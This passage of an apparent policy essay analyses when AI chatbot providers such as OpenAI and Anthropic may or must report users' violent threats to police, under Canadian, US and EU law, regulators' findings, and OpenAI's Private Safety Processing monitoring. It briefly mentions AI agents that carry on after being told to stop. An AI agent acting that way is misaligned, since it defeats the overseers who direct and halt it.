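The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived being shot in the head and neck, sued in March. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits around the start of September, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for them because it had left mediation. The province filed its own suit in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. OpenAI has sought to have dozens of the earlier claims dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern local policing, mental health treatment and gun rules. No court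 has tested the allegations.

To prove negligence, claimants will normally have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty. The closest Californian precedent is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI can answer that it is not a therapist and that, as far as anyone knows, the user named no victim. The Gebala family alleges that OpenAI knowingly let ChatGPT give the shooter "pseudo-psychological treatment". If a court accepted that claim, the case would be closer to *Tarasoff*.

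Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation in February unless OpenAI changed its approach. On 12 March the government introduced Bill C-22, which would let police ask a court for permission to request subscriber information or transmission data from foreign companies. Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) notes that the bill does not address calls to make AI companies report troubling behaviour. The bill would help police who already have a suspect, but in June 2025 the police did not know of anyone to ask about.

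### What the law allowed

Section 7(3) of PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for companies, lists the cases in which a company may disclose personal information without consent. Under paragraph (d), a company may inform a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. Under paragraph (e), it may inform anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. A company that uses paragraph (e), but not one that uses paragraph (d), must tell the user about the disclosure in writing without delay, which could be dangerous if the user is armed.

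In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what communications companies may disclose, and by Pfefferkorn's reasoning, it would cover AI providers. Section 2702 permits disclosure to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. Congress removed the word "immediate" before "danger" in 2002, so this exception is somewhat wider than OpenAI's old threshold. But the act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body, so the exception does not clearly cover sending the text of a chat directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could have sent the chat through the FBI, or argued that the user had consented to disclosure by accepting its terms.

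In the EU, a provider that believed the man in Ghent was about to poison his manager could call the police on the basis of vital interests. Legitimate interests would also cover less urgent cases. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a controller has a legitimate interest in reporting possible criminal acts or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. This is compatible with *Meta*, which concerned collecting data for the police in general, not reporting a threat that a company found while protecting its own service.

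The provider would still have to limit what it sends. A report needs the man's identity and his questions about the car park and the pesticide, but the rest of his chat history probably is not needed. It is harder to decide whether to mention his depression. Article 9's exception for vital interests doesn't apply, because he is capable of consenting, so leaving the depression out is legally safer. But knowing about it might lead the police to bring a mental health worker.

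| Provision | Permits or requires a report | What triggers it | Must the danger be urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(d) | Permits | Reasonable grounds to believe that the data relate to an offence | For future offences, yes: "about to be committed" |
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | Permits | An emergency threatening life, health or security | Yes |
| 18 USC 2702(b)(8) | Permits | Good-faith belief in an emergency with danger of death or serious injury | Yes |
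| GDPR, vital interests | Permits | A need to protect someone's life | In practice, yes |
| GDPR, legitimate interests with recital 50 | Permits | A possible crime or threat to public security | No |
| DSA, Article 18 | Requires, for hosting services | Suspicion of an offence threatening life or safety | No, a likely offence is enough |

### Whether privacy law prevented the report

OpenAI did not report the account to the police because it did not meet the company's own threshold. O'Leary gave this as the reason and mentioned no legal obstacle. She also wrote that the company would now refer the same account, although neither PIPEDA nor the American act had changed in the meantime.

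The law still has some relevance, though. The American emergency exception depends on the provider's good-faith belief, while PIPEDA's requires an actual emergency, and reviewers who saw no imminent plan would have struggled to rely on either. Paragraph (d) of PIPEDA requires only reasonable grounds to expect a crime, but a description of gun violence can be fiction, and without the chats it is impossible to say whether OpenAI had such grounds. A company that wants to stay safely within these exceptions has a reason to set a high threshold for reporting users. Even so, the American exception allows for honest mistakes and paragraph (d) doesn't require certainty, so a company whose own staff were arguing for a call to the police could have made a respectable legal case for calling.

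Concern for privacy affected OpenAI's choice, even if privacy law did not require it. The company told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

### The European duty to report

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than the Canadian and American exceptions. A hosting service that becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned and provide all relevant information. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those already committed. If the service can't tell which member state is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, or both.

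Article 18 binds a chatbot provider only if the provider hosts what users write. A saved chat history looks much like hosting, because the provider stores the user's words at the user's request, but a request from a business customer under zero data retention (ZDR) does not. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine does not settle the question, because Article 18 applies to hosting services and not to search engines as such.

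If the article does apply, a provider that waits for an "imminent and credible" risk is probably waiting too long, because the law requires only suspicion of a likely crime. The provider would also no longer need to balance interests before a referral, since the GDPR's basis for legal obligations would cover it. That would not extend to the scan, because a recital to the DSA states that the act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. The duty begins when the provider becomes aware of something suspicious, which most naturally means when a reviewer has read the conversation. A raw classifier score would be a poor reason to call the police, because most flags for rare dangers are false.

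National criminal law can also impose a duty to report. In Germany, for example, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits an offence if they tell neither the authorities nor the intended victim. A reviewer in Berlin might therefore be personally required to report such a plan when a colleague in California is not.

### Anthropic's reports

Early on Saturday 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next night she allegedly mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". According to an arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, staff reviewed them because of their severity, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her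 at home without incident, and she is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude as a diary. When the article was published, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation.

The decision looks easy compared with Tumbler Ridge. As the police describe it, she named a target, a means and a recent step towards getting the means. If a provider should ever call the police without a court order, it should do so in a case like this. It is less clear whether she committed a crime. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and a diary entry typed to a machine does not clearly fit that description. The prosecution can reply that Anthropic tells users its staff may read flagged chats, so a notice meant to protect users' privacy could help convict her.

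Anthropic has confirmed an earlier referral to the police. One Friday in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic banned the user and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. A spokesperson called this the safeguards process "working as intended". The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

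On 24 November, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, South Korea, was annoyed by Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. They traced him through his IP address and went to his home on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby. 김 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that the officers judged him to be no danger and closed the matter on the spot. They arrived eight days after the threat, which would have been far too late if he had really had a bomb.

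The Korean police must also decide whether an angry remark to a chatbot is punishable. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) relays a broadcaster's report that officers were studying the question because the man had not posted his threat in a public forum.

Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's support service. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police details identifying the user, sometimes even though its own security staff doubted the threat.

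One user threatened on 29 July to bring 20 pounds of plastic explosive to Anthropic's office that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat to the police the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police did not consider it credible, since no attack had happened, and the offices were closed that week anyway. Another user, in Oklahoma, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol after he failed to get a refund. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and took the threat seriously, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The user later said the company had done what it was supposed to do.

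It is hard to call the July case an emergency that required disclosure without delay, because the threatened time had passed and the analyst saw no danger. The Stored Communications Act also allows disclosures necessary to protect the provider's rights or property, and Anthropic could cite that exception or the user's consent. The company's reasons are understandable, since an employer has to take threats to its staff seriously and may want a record in case the user writes again. But Anthropic was the alleged victim and also decided whether to disclose, which is a reason for someone outside the security team to approve such a report.

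### Published thresholds and figures

OpenAI's wording is the most specific. It reports conversations when its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", though it has since added flexibility to this standard. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Anthropic says it normally gives user information to authorities only under valid legal process, but may disclose data if it believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death and that sharing the information without delay may help avert it. Brinsa objects that users can learn from this what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that do not lead to a report. The San Francisco records support the objection, because a user who read the policy would not expect Anthropic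 to report a threat that its analyst did not believe.

Google has long told users that it may inform a government agency if it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and bomb threats. The standard covers all Google products, not just Gemini. It doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so as written it is looser than the other two.

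A recent total is available only for OpenAI among the three companies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 30 October announcement that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or a little more than two a day. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it also gave no baseline, so nobody can tell how far the number has risen since Tumbler Ridge. For Anthropic, the nine San Francisco reports cover only one police force and only threats against the company. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware count in which the Florida chat was at least the third to reach the police since August.

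A service with hundreds of millions of users that makes two referrals a day is not reporting people routinely. But it is hard to judge from the total whether the referrals are any good. If the police found a weapon or a plan in 100 of the 200 cases, OpenAI's threshold might be too high, because the cases just below it would probably contain real dangers too. If they found something in only two, the company would be sending officers to many harmless people. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be most useful if it included how many conversations staff reviewed, how many they referred in each country, and what the police found.

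### How low the threshold should be

The case for a lower threshold is that a missed attack cannot be undone. British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but nobody can know what officers would have done with a report in June 2025, or whether its effect would have lasted eight months. Local police may also know things that a provider doesn't, such as earlier calls to the house or a registered gun, and could combine them with a report that looks weak alone. This seems the best argument for reporting less certain cases, though it works only if the police have time to check them.

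Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that a vast amount of what people write to services like ChatGPT could suggest some risk, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. A lower threshold for reporting would lead providers to report many more people who are angry, writing fiction or in distress. In the Korean case, a bad joke brought armed police close to a man's home. American police have killed people during welfare checks, so an unnecessary report can lead to a death. The provider also can't take a report back. It can delete its own record of a dismissed suspicion, but the police keep theirs under other rules.

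People may also stop confiding in chatbots, including some whom a conversation might have calmed. There is little direct evidence of this for AI, but therapists have faced a similar problem since *Tarasoff*. In a 2014 article comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or kept quiet about violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One statistical study of therapy is not enough to show that the same would happen with chatbots, which do not treat anyone and may encourage a violent user instead of helping. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more reports always mean fewer deaths.

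Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said at a conference in Victoria in March that Canadians need protection from imminent harms, but in a way that protects their privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds". He did not say what those thresholds would be. His emphasis on imminence is closer to OpenAI's old test than to the demands that followed the shooting. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the commissioner can issue findings but not orders or fines, so he could not impose a threshold.

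Opinion was already divided in February. Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, thought that OpenAI's high standard for reporting users "sounds quite reasonable", given what was known of it. He compared a reporting duty for chatbot companies to requiring Google to monitor emails, and wanted companies to publish their standards before Parliament considered setting one. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state.

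Geist is right that publication should come first, because legislators can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what the current ones produce. But publishing the standard wouldn't have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge. To cover that case, a threshold would have to give less weight to imminence and more to severity and persistence. For example, a company would refer a user who returns to the idea of a mass shooting over several days and seems to have access to guns. A trained specialist should make that judgment, and the company should tell the police how uncertain it is so that they can begin with a phone call or a check of their own records.

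Providers can also respond without contacting the police. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and will be able to end conversations fixated on it. Providers can use these measures on many more people than they can refer to the police, because a mistake does less damage. However, the measures require the system to examine a user's recent chats, and a person whose chat ends abruptly may move to another chatbot.

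### Why a duty to search could weaken prosecutions

If American legislators require providers to search for attackers, the providers may count as government agents under the Fourth Amendment, and courts could exclude the evidence they find. The same constitutional problem arises when the law compels companies to search for child abuse images.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a report that AOL made after its software matched an image attached to an email with a known child abuse image. AOL sent the email and all four attachments to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which by law receives such reports, and an analyst there opened them all. The court held that the centre was a governmental entity or at least a government agent, and that it had searched the email without a warrant. The analyst's search went further than AOL's software,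 which had matched only one of the images. A later ruling still let the prosecution use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

The court ruled on the centre's search and did not hold that AOL was a government agent. Courts have generally accepted that a company's searches remain private even if it must report what it happens to find. A duty to search is much more likely to make the searches government action. In *Skinner* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to drug tests that were optional for railway companies, because federal rules had removed the legal barriers to testing and made it plain that the government wanted the tests done. An American law that required AI providers to scan chats for planned violence would go further than those rules, and strong official pressure might be enough to bring the scans under the Fourth Amendment without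 such a law.

This difficulty is less serious for planned violence than for child abuse images. If the police prevent a shooting, most people would accept the exclusion of the chat from the trial. But without the chat, prosecutors would find it harder to keep a dangerous person in custody, and a duty that covered every provider would put many cases at risk at once. The Fourth Amendment also gives little protection to foreigners abroad, so it would not have helped a user in Tumbler Ridge. A Canadian duty to scan would have to satisfy the Canadian Charter's own protection against unreasonable searches.

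A law could instead require providers to report serious threats that their reviewers have already read, and leave scanning voluntary. Providers could then avoid the duty by reviewing less, so such a law would work best if they had other reasons to review conversations, such as fear of lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge.

*Ackerman* also gives providers a reason to have staff read more of a conversation before they refer it. The police can generally look again at what a private company has already examined, but they may need a warrant to open the rest. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled against an officer who had opened images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. If a reviewer follows data minimisation and reads only the flagged message, the police have less to act on immediately. It is usually still better for the provider to send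 what the reviewer has read and preserve the rest while the police apply for a warrant.

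## What data protection authorities have decided

Data protection authorities have investigated AI companies mainly over their training data. None appears to have decided whether a provider may scan private chats for signs of planned violence, how long it may keep unflagged chats, or when it may report a user to the police. Regulators' closest guidance is for social media and only partly fits chatbots.

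### Guidance on content moderation

The most detailed guidance is *Content moderation and data protection* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It is mainly for services whose users can see each other's posts and that have duties under the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on illegal and harmful online content. A chat between one person and a model doesn't fit that description, although a group chat may. Social media moderation is still very similar to the monitoring of AI conversations, since in both, companies run classifiers, have staff check the flags and ban people who break the rules.

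The ICO thinks a company enforcing its own rules is likely to have a legitimate interest in finding content that breaks them. The company must still show that the processing is necessary and that it has a compelling reason for the intrusion. Before moderation starts, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the ICO first. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider would need an assessment before introducing a weapons classifier in the UK.

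The ICO is fairly strict about sensitive data. A company that moderates posts in which identifiable users state their political views is processing special category data, even if it doesn't intend to. If a moderator could guess someone's religion from their clothes, the company isn't processing such data unless it intends to use the guess. A classifier run on the Ghent man's letter would therefore process health data, because he explicitly mentions his treatment. In an ICO example close to misuse monitoring, a service scans uploads for content promoting suicide, passes likely cases to a moderator, and contacts the emergency services if the user seems to be in immediate danger. The service needs a legal basis and an extra condition for health data for both the analysis and the referral. Such a condition is easier to find in the UK, where the law offers several.

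The advice on human moderators is the most useful part for AI providers. A company must not use other information from the account if the content alone is enough for an accurate decision, but otherwise the moderator may need the user's earlier posts or past violations. The ICO also describes staged review, in which moderators have to apply for access to anything beyond the content, but lists it as something companies could do, not something they must or should do. A provider that opens the whole conversation at once is therefore not automatically in breach, as long as it can show that its reviewers need the context.

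The ICO sets no retention period, but it forbids companies from keeping data indefinitely "just in case". It says a contractor that supplies a classifier may not need the text after analysing it, while one that handles appeals may need it for longer. If a user wins an appeal, the company must take reasonable steps to correct or erase the record of the violation.

Some of the advice on automated decisions is out of date because the UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, but one distinction is still helpful. Software that removes exact copies of known illegal material is not necessarily making the decision, because people have already decided that the material is illegal. A classifier that predicts whether new content breaks a rule is much more likely to be making a solely automated decision. A ban based on an exact match with a known abuse image is therefore easier to defend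 than one based on a probe's score.

The ICO left behaviour identification and user profiling out of this guidance and planned to cover them separately. This makes the guidance least helpful for cross-session detection, which depends on both techniques and requires providers to store the most data.

### What the EDPB says about voluntary scanning

In its September 2025 draft guidelines on the EU's DSA, the EDPB stated that the DSA does not override the GDPR, so a company that voluntarily looks for illegal content normally still has to pass the legitimate interests test. Skadden's *Platform Regulation and Privacy* (2025) adds that the company should document its assessment. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the company will probably also need an impact assessment.

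According to *The Digital Services Act And The GDPR* (Galea, 2025), the EDPB also warned that even a small error rate on the largest platforms can affect tens of thousands of users, and that automatically suspending an account may fall under Article 22. The industry group DOT Europe (2025) objected that the EDPB had not explained why moderation would have the serious effects that Article 22 requires, and argued that most moderation decisions do not. This is probably right about removing a single post, but much less convincing about a permanent ban.

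EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, made the opposite complaint in its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines*. It argued that the EDPB risked concentrating on how to reconcile the two laws procedurally, without asking whether some of the processing is compatible with fundamental rights at all. The objection is even stronger for chatbots, because advice on how to scan public posts lawfully does not settle whether a company should scan what someone writes in private.

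The draft also has no chapter on Article 18 of the DSA, which requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life. It gives the EDPB's views on suspending an account, but not on how much of a conversation a company should send to the police.

### How the EU's own regulator has its chats scanned

Staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, use GPT@EC, a European Commission chatbot service that gives officials access to several companies' models. According to an EDPS data protection notice from May 2026, the service's AI Safety Scanner runs on the institutions' own premises and checks every prompt and answer for "abusive or inappropriate content".

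| Principle | What the EDPS describes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | A task in the public interest, as the basis for using GPT@EC in general | The basis for the scanner in particular, and the exception for any sensitive data |
| Purpose limitation | Detecting and reducing abusive use; no training on inputs or outputs | What counts as "inappropriate" |
| Data minimisation | The scanner processes text on the fly; cloud companies store none of it | Why the audit log needs every prompt and answer |
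| Storage limitation | Nothing kept for the scanning itself; audit logs kept for one year | Why audits need a full year |
| Security | Encrypted chat details that nobody can read in the clear, including administrators | Who could decrypt them for an investigation |

The scanner itself keeps nothing, but the system stores the prompt, the answer and the scanner's result for each interaction in an encrypted audit log. It is hard to see how anyone could use that log for an audit if nobody can decrypt it. If an investigator can decrypt it, the EDPS should tell its staff who that is and under what conditions, especially since it may ask the Commission for information in disciplinary proceedings.

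A year is far longer than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API text. The encryption reduces the risk of keeping text longer, but it isn't evidence that a year is necessary. A private provider also couldn't rely on the same legal basis.

The Commission has had the cloud companies' own abuse monitoring switched off, and the cloud companies' contracts restrict them from viewing prompts or answers. The EDPS therefore uses a system that scans every message, but the company supplying the model does not do the scanning. This is one employer's choice about a work tool, not a ruling on consumer chatbots. But it suggests that the EDPS objects less to scanning itself than a strict reading of the law on sensitive data might imply.

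### The Canadian findings on ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a three-year investigation into OpenAI. They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already retired from ChatGPT, but they also considered the company's newer safeguards. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists seven issues, from consent to accountability, none of which is misuse monitoring.

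The regulators accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. They found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from the web. They found its use of people's chats to improve the models proportionate, because it separated the chats from accounts and filtered out some identifying details. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on chats, because many users did not expect this use or the possibility that human trainers would read what they wrote.

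This finding is difficult to apply to monitoring, which cannot depend on consent. PIPEDA allows a company to collect information without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or of the law, if asking for consent would compromise the information. A provider could use that exception to investigate a flagged user, but scanning every user is harder to describe as an investigation, and the regulators have not said whether the exception covers it.

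The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), comes closest to discussing misuse monitoring in its chapter on retention. OpenAI told the regulators that it deleted conversations within 30 days when a user closed an account or turned off chat history, with limited exceptions for "anti-fraud, legal, or other similar purposes". Chats kept for safety reasons presumably fall under these exceptions. In that chapter, the regulators did not examine how many chats OpenAI kept under them or for how long. They concentrated on training data and found that OpenAI had released its models without a finished retention policy and had no deletion schedule for raw web data.

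The report also mentions that companies in British Columbia and Quebec must keep personal information for at least a year if they use it to make certain decisions about the person concerned. A ban is very likely such a decision. If so, a provider could not delete the chats behind a ban after 30 days, and the banned user would have time to ask for them. The requirement would also still have applied at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia, which came eight months after OpenAI banned the account. The rule does not justify keeping chats that led to no decision.

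The regulators excluded the many possible uses of ChatGPT from their investigation, but "strongly" encouraged OpenAI to have robust measures against uses that break its rules or are otherwise inappropriate. They did not say whether those measures should include scanning chats or having staff read them. A provider could cite this passage to support monitoring in general, but hardly to support any particular classifier or storage period.

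On openness, the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI had not explained clearly enough where its training data came from. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had told users of the free web version too little about training on their chats. OpenAI promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them. The regulators also found that its export tool did not always include everything OpenAI held about a user, and OpenAI promised clearer exports by November. On accountability, the regulators faulted OpenAI for launching ChatGPT before it had a retention policy or had measured how accurate the model was about individuals.

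Outcomes differed because the regulators apply different laws. The federal commissioner interpreted PIPEDA flexibly and considered every issue resolved on the condition that OpenAI keeps its commitments. Alberta and British Columbia have more explicit rules on consent, and their regulators concluded that OpenAI could never obtain valid consent for the data it had scraped from the web. Quebec's regulator considered the consent and retention issues unresolved. It held that a company must tell users about each specific purpose when it collects their data, and that providing retention periods on request was not enough. A provider could face the same objection in Quebec if it keeps deleted chats for unspecified "similar purposes".

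These findings rest largely on what OpenAI told the regulators. The regulators interviewed employees and tested ChatGPT themselves, but OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. OpenAI will send them quarterly reports with supporting evidence until it has met its commitments. But without access to the systems, a regulator would find it very hard to check whether a provider deletes a dismissed flag or limits which employees can open a chat.

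### Italy's decisions and the European taskforce

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to act against chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. At the end of March it issued a similar order against OpenAI, shortly after a fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after adding an age check and a way for users to object to their data being used for training.

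In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not adequately told people how it used their data, had failed to report a data breach to the Garante and had no proper age verification. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulled decision is weak support for any wider rule, and none of the violations concerned checking chats for misuse.

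The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025, again over the legal basis, transparency and age checks. Both cases still matter for misuse monitoring because the Garante asked what legal basis each company had identified at the time. A provider that works out its legitimate interests only after a complaint about its classifiers would face the same difficulty.

The Italian order against OpenAI also led the EDPB to set up a taskforce in April 2023. OpenAI then had no EU office that would have placed it under a single national regulator, so several authorities were investigating it at once. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce gave preliminary views on five stages: collecting training data, filtering it, training, handling prompts and answers, and training on prompts. It did not treat misuse detection as a separate stage.

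One of its conclusions applies to monitoring anyway. The taskforce expected that people would sooner or later type personal data into a public chatbot, and held that OpenAI could not use its terms to pass responsibility to them. So a provider that warns users not to enter anything sensitive, as OpenAI and Google do, still has its duties when a reviewer opens the chat. The Canadian regulators accepted a similar warning as one of OpenAI's commitments, but as a way to inform users, not a substitute for other safeguards.

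### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices privacy by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

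These are demands for evidence, and the FTC has not found that either company broke the law. On privacy, it would probably ask whether a company's practices match its promises. For example, a provider that promises to delete chats within 30 days but keeps flagged ones for two years has to disclose the exception clearly enough for users to notice it. Anthropic discloses such an exception, so a dispute would more likely be about whether the disclosure is prominent enough. But the questions about safety incidents could push the companies to keep more records, because a provider with few would find it hard to show how well its safeguards worked.

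### Protecting minors with less data

Regulators' demands for more monitoring and less data conflict most when the users are children. When the Garante blocked Replika, it complained that the app did not shut out even users who said they were under age. To act on such a statement, a company's software has to recognise it in the conversation. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and how they use and share personal information from those conversations.

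The EDPB's *GDPR and DSA how they interact* (2025) says that platforms protecting minors should generally avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, such as asking for a government ID. If an age range gives reasonable certainty, a platform should not verify the exact date of birth. It should store only the fact that the user meets the conditions for using the service. This advice concerns online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so it applies to a private chatbot at most by analogy.

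DOT Europe complained that this put platforms in "an impossible situation", because the Commission's guidelines on minors treat age verification as proportionate in some cases. The Commission has also promoted an age verification app based on government-issued identity credentials. The conflict may be smaller than DOT Europe suggests, since an app can confirm that someone is over 18 without giving the platform their name, though only if they have the app and are willing to use it.

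A chatbot provider can instead estimate age from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT, using signals such as how old an account is and when its owner is usually active. An adult the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie. The method spares most users an identity check, but it requires profiling everyone, and its mistakes lead to the collection of face images.

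A provider could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the result of the age estimate, such as a flag that the account should have teenage protections, and deleting the data behind it. The user would then have no record to use in challenging a wrong estimate. They could still correct it by proving their age, but that might require the kind of identity check that the EDPB wants platforms to avoid.

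## Monitoring systems that leave the data with the customer

A provider that estimates a user's age can keep the estimate and delete the data behind it, but to detect an attack spread over several conversations, its software has to go back and read the earlier ones, so they have to be stored. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a monitoring system for business customers. In the main version of each, the customer stores the conversations instead of the provider, automated systems search them for patterns of misuse, and the provider's staff don't read them.

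### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. OpenAI's older checks for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) judge each request separately. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), such checks can miss, for example, people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. The company also wants to catch AI agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop.

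When a customer's software sends a request, the prompt and the model's response go into storage that the customer controls. Automated systems search the stored content for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives a safety signal, which contains only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account.

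The customer's own staff investigate, using the alert and the conversations in their storage. If they disagree with OpenAI's decision, they can appeal and choose how much of the text to share. OpenAI's staff cannot open the content even when the software has flagged it. The usual exception for suspected child abuse images still applies.

In August OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it would store the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its staff would have no copy of the keys. The monitoring software must still decrypt the text to read it, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the software would do this without giving employees access. Confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware, is one possible answer. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses it as a way to have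 strong safeguards without routine human access. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one.

### Private Retention and Safety Retention

OpenAI now documents three arrangements, which protect the customer to very different degrees. The first, ZDR with PSP, is the version with customer-controlled storage. Customers must set up that storage and meet other technical and operational requirements.

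Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. A customer may come under this policy without choosing it, because OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice, and then stores that customer's content this way. OpenAI may not keep all the content, because its documentation for one interface, the Decisions API, refers to retaining flagged content and a sample of requests under the Private Retention policy.

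The exception for legal requirements shows how Private Retention differs from the option OpenAI described in August. If a person at OpenAI can read the logs when the law requires it, the company can presumably decrypt them. The documentation also does not mention customer-controlled keys. Customers therefore depend on OpenAI to enforce its own access rules. A court could also order OpenAI to preserve these logs, as one did with ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

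Safety Retention protects the customer least, because staff may read flagged content. OpenAI can impose it only where severe risks make it reasonably necessary, but sets no such condition for moving a customer to Private Retention. A bank negotiating a zero data retention (ZDR) contract should therefore ask when OpenAI would move it to Private Retention, and whether it could refuse and keep using the model.

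### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

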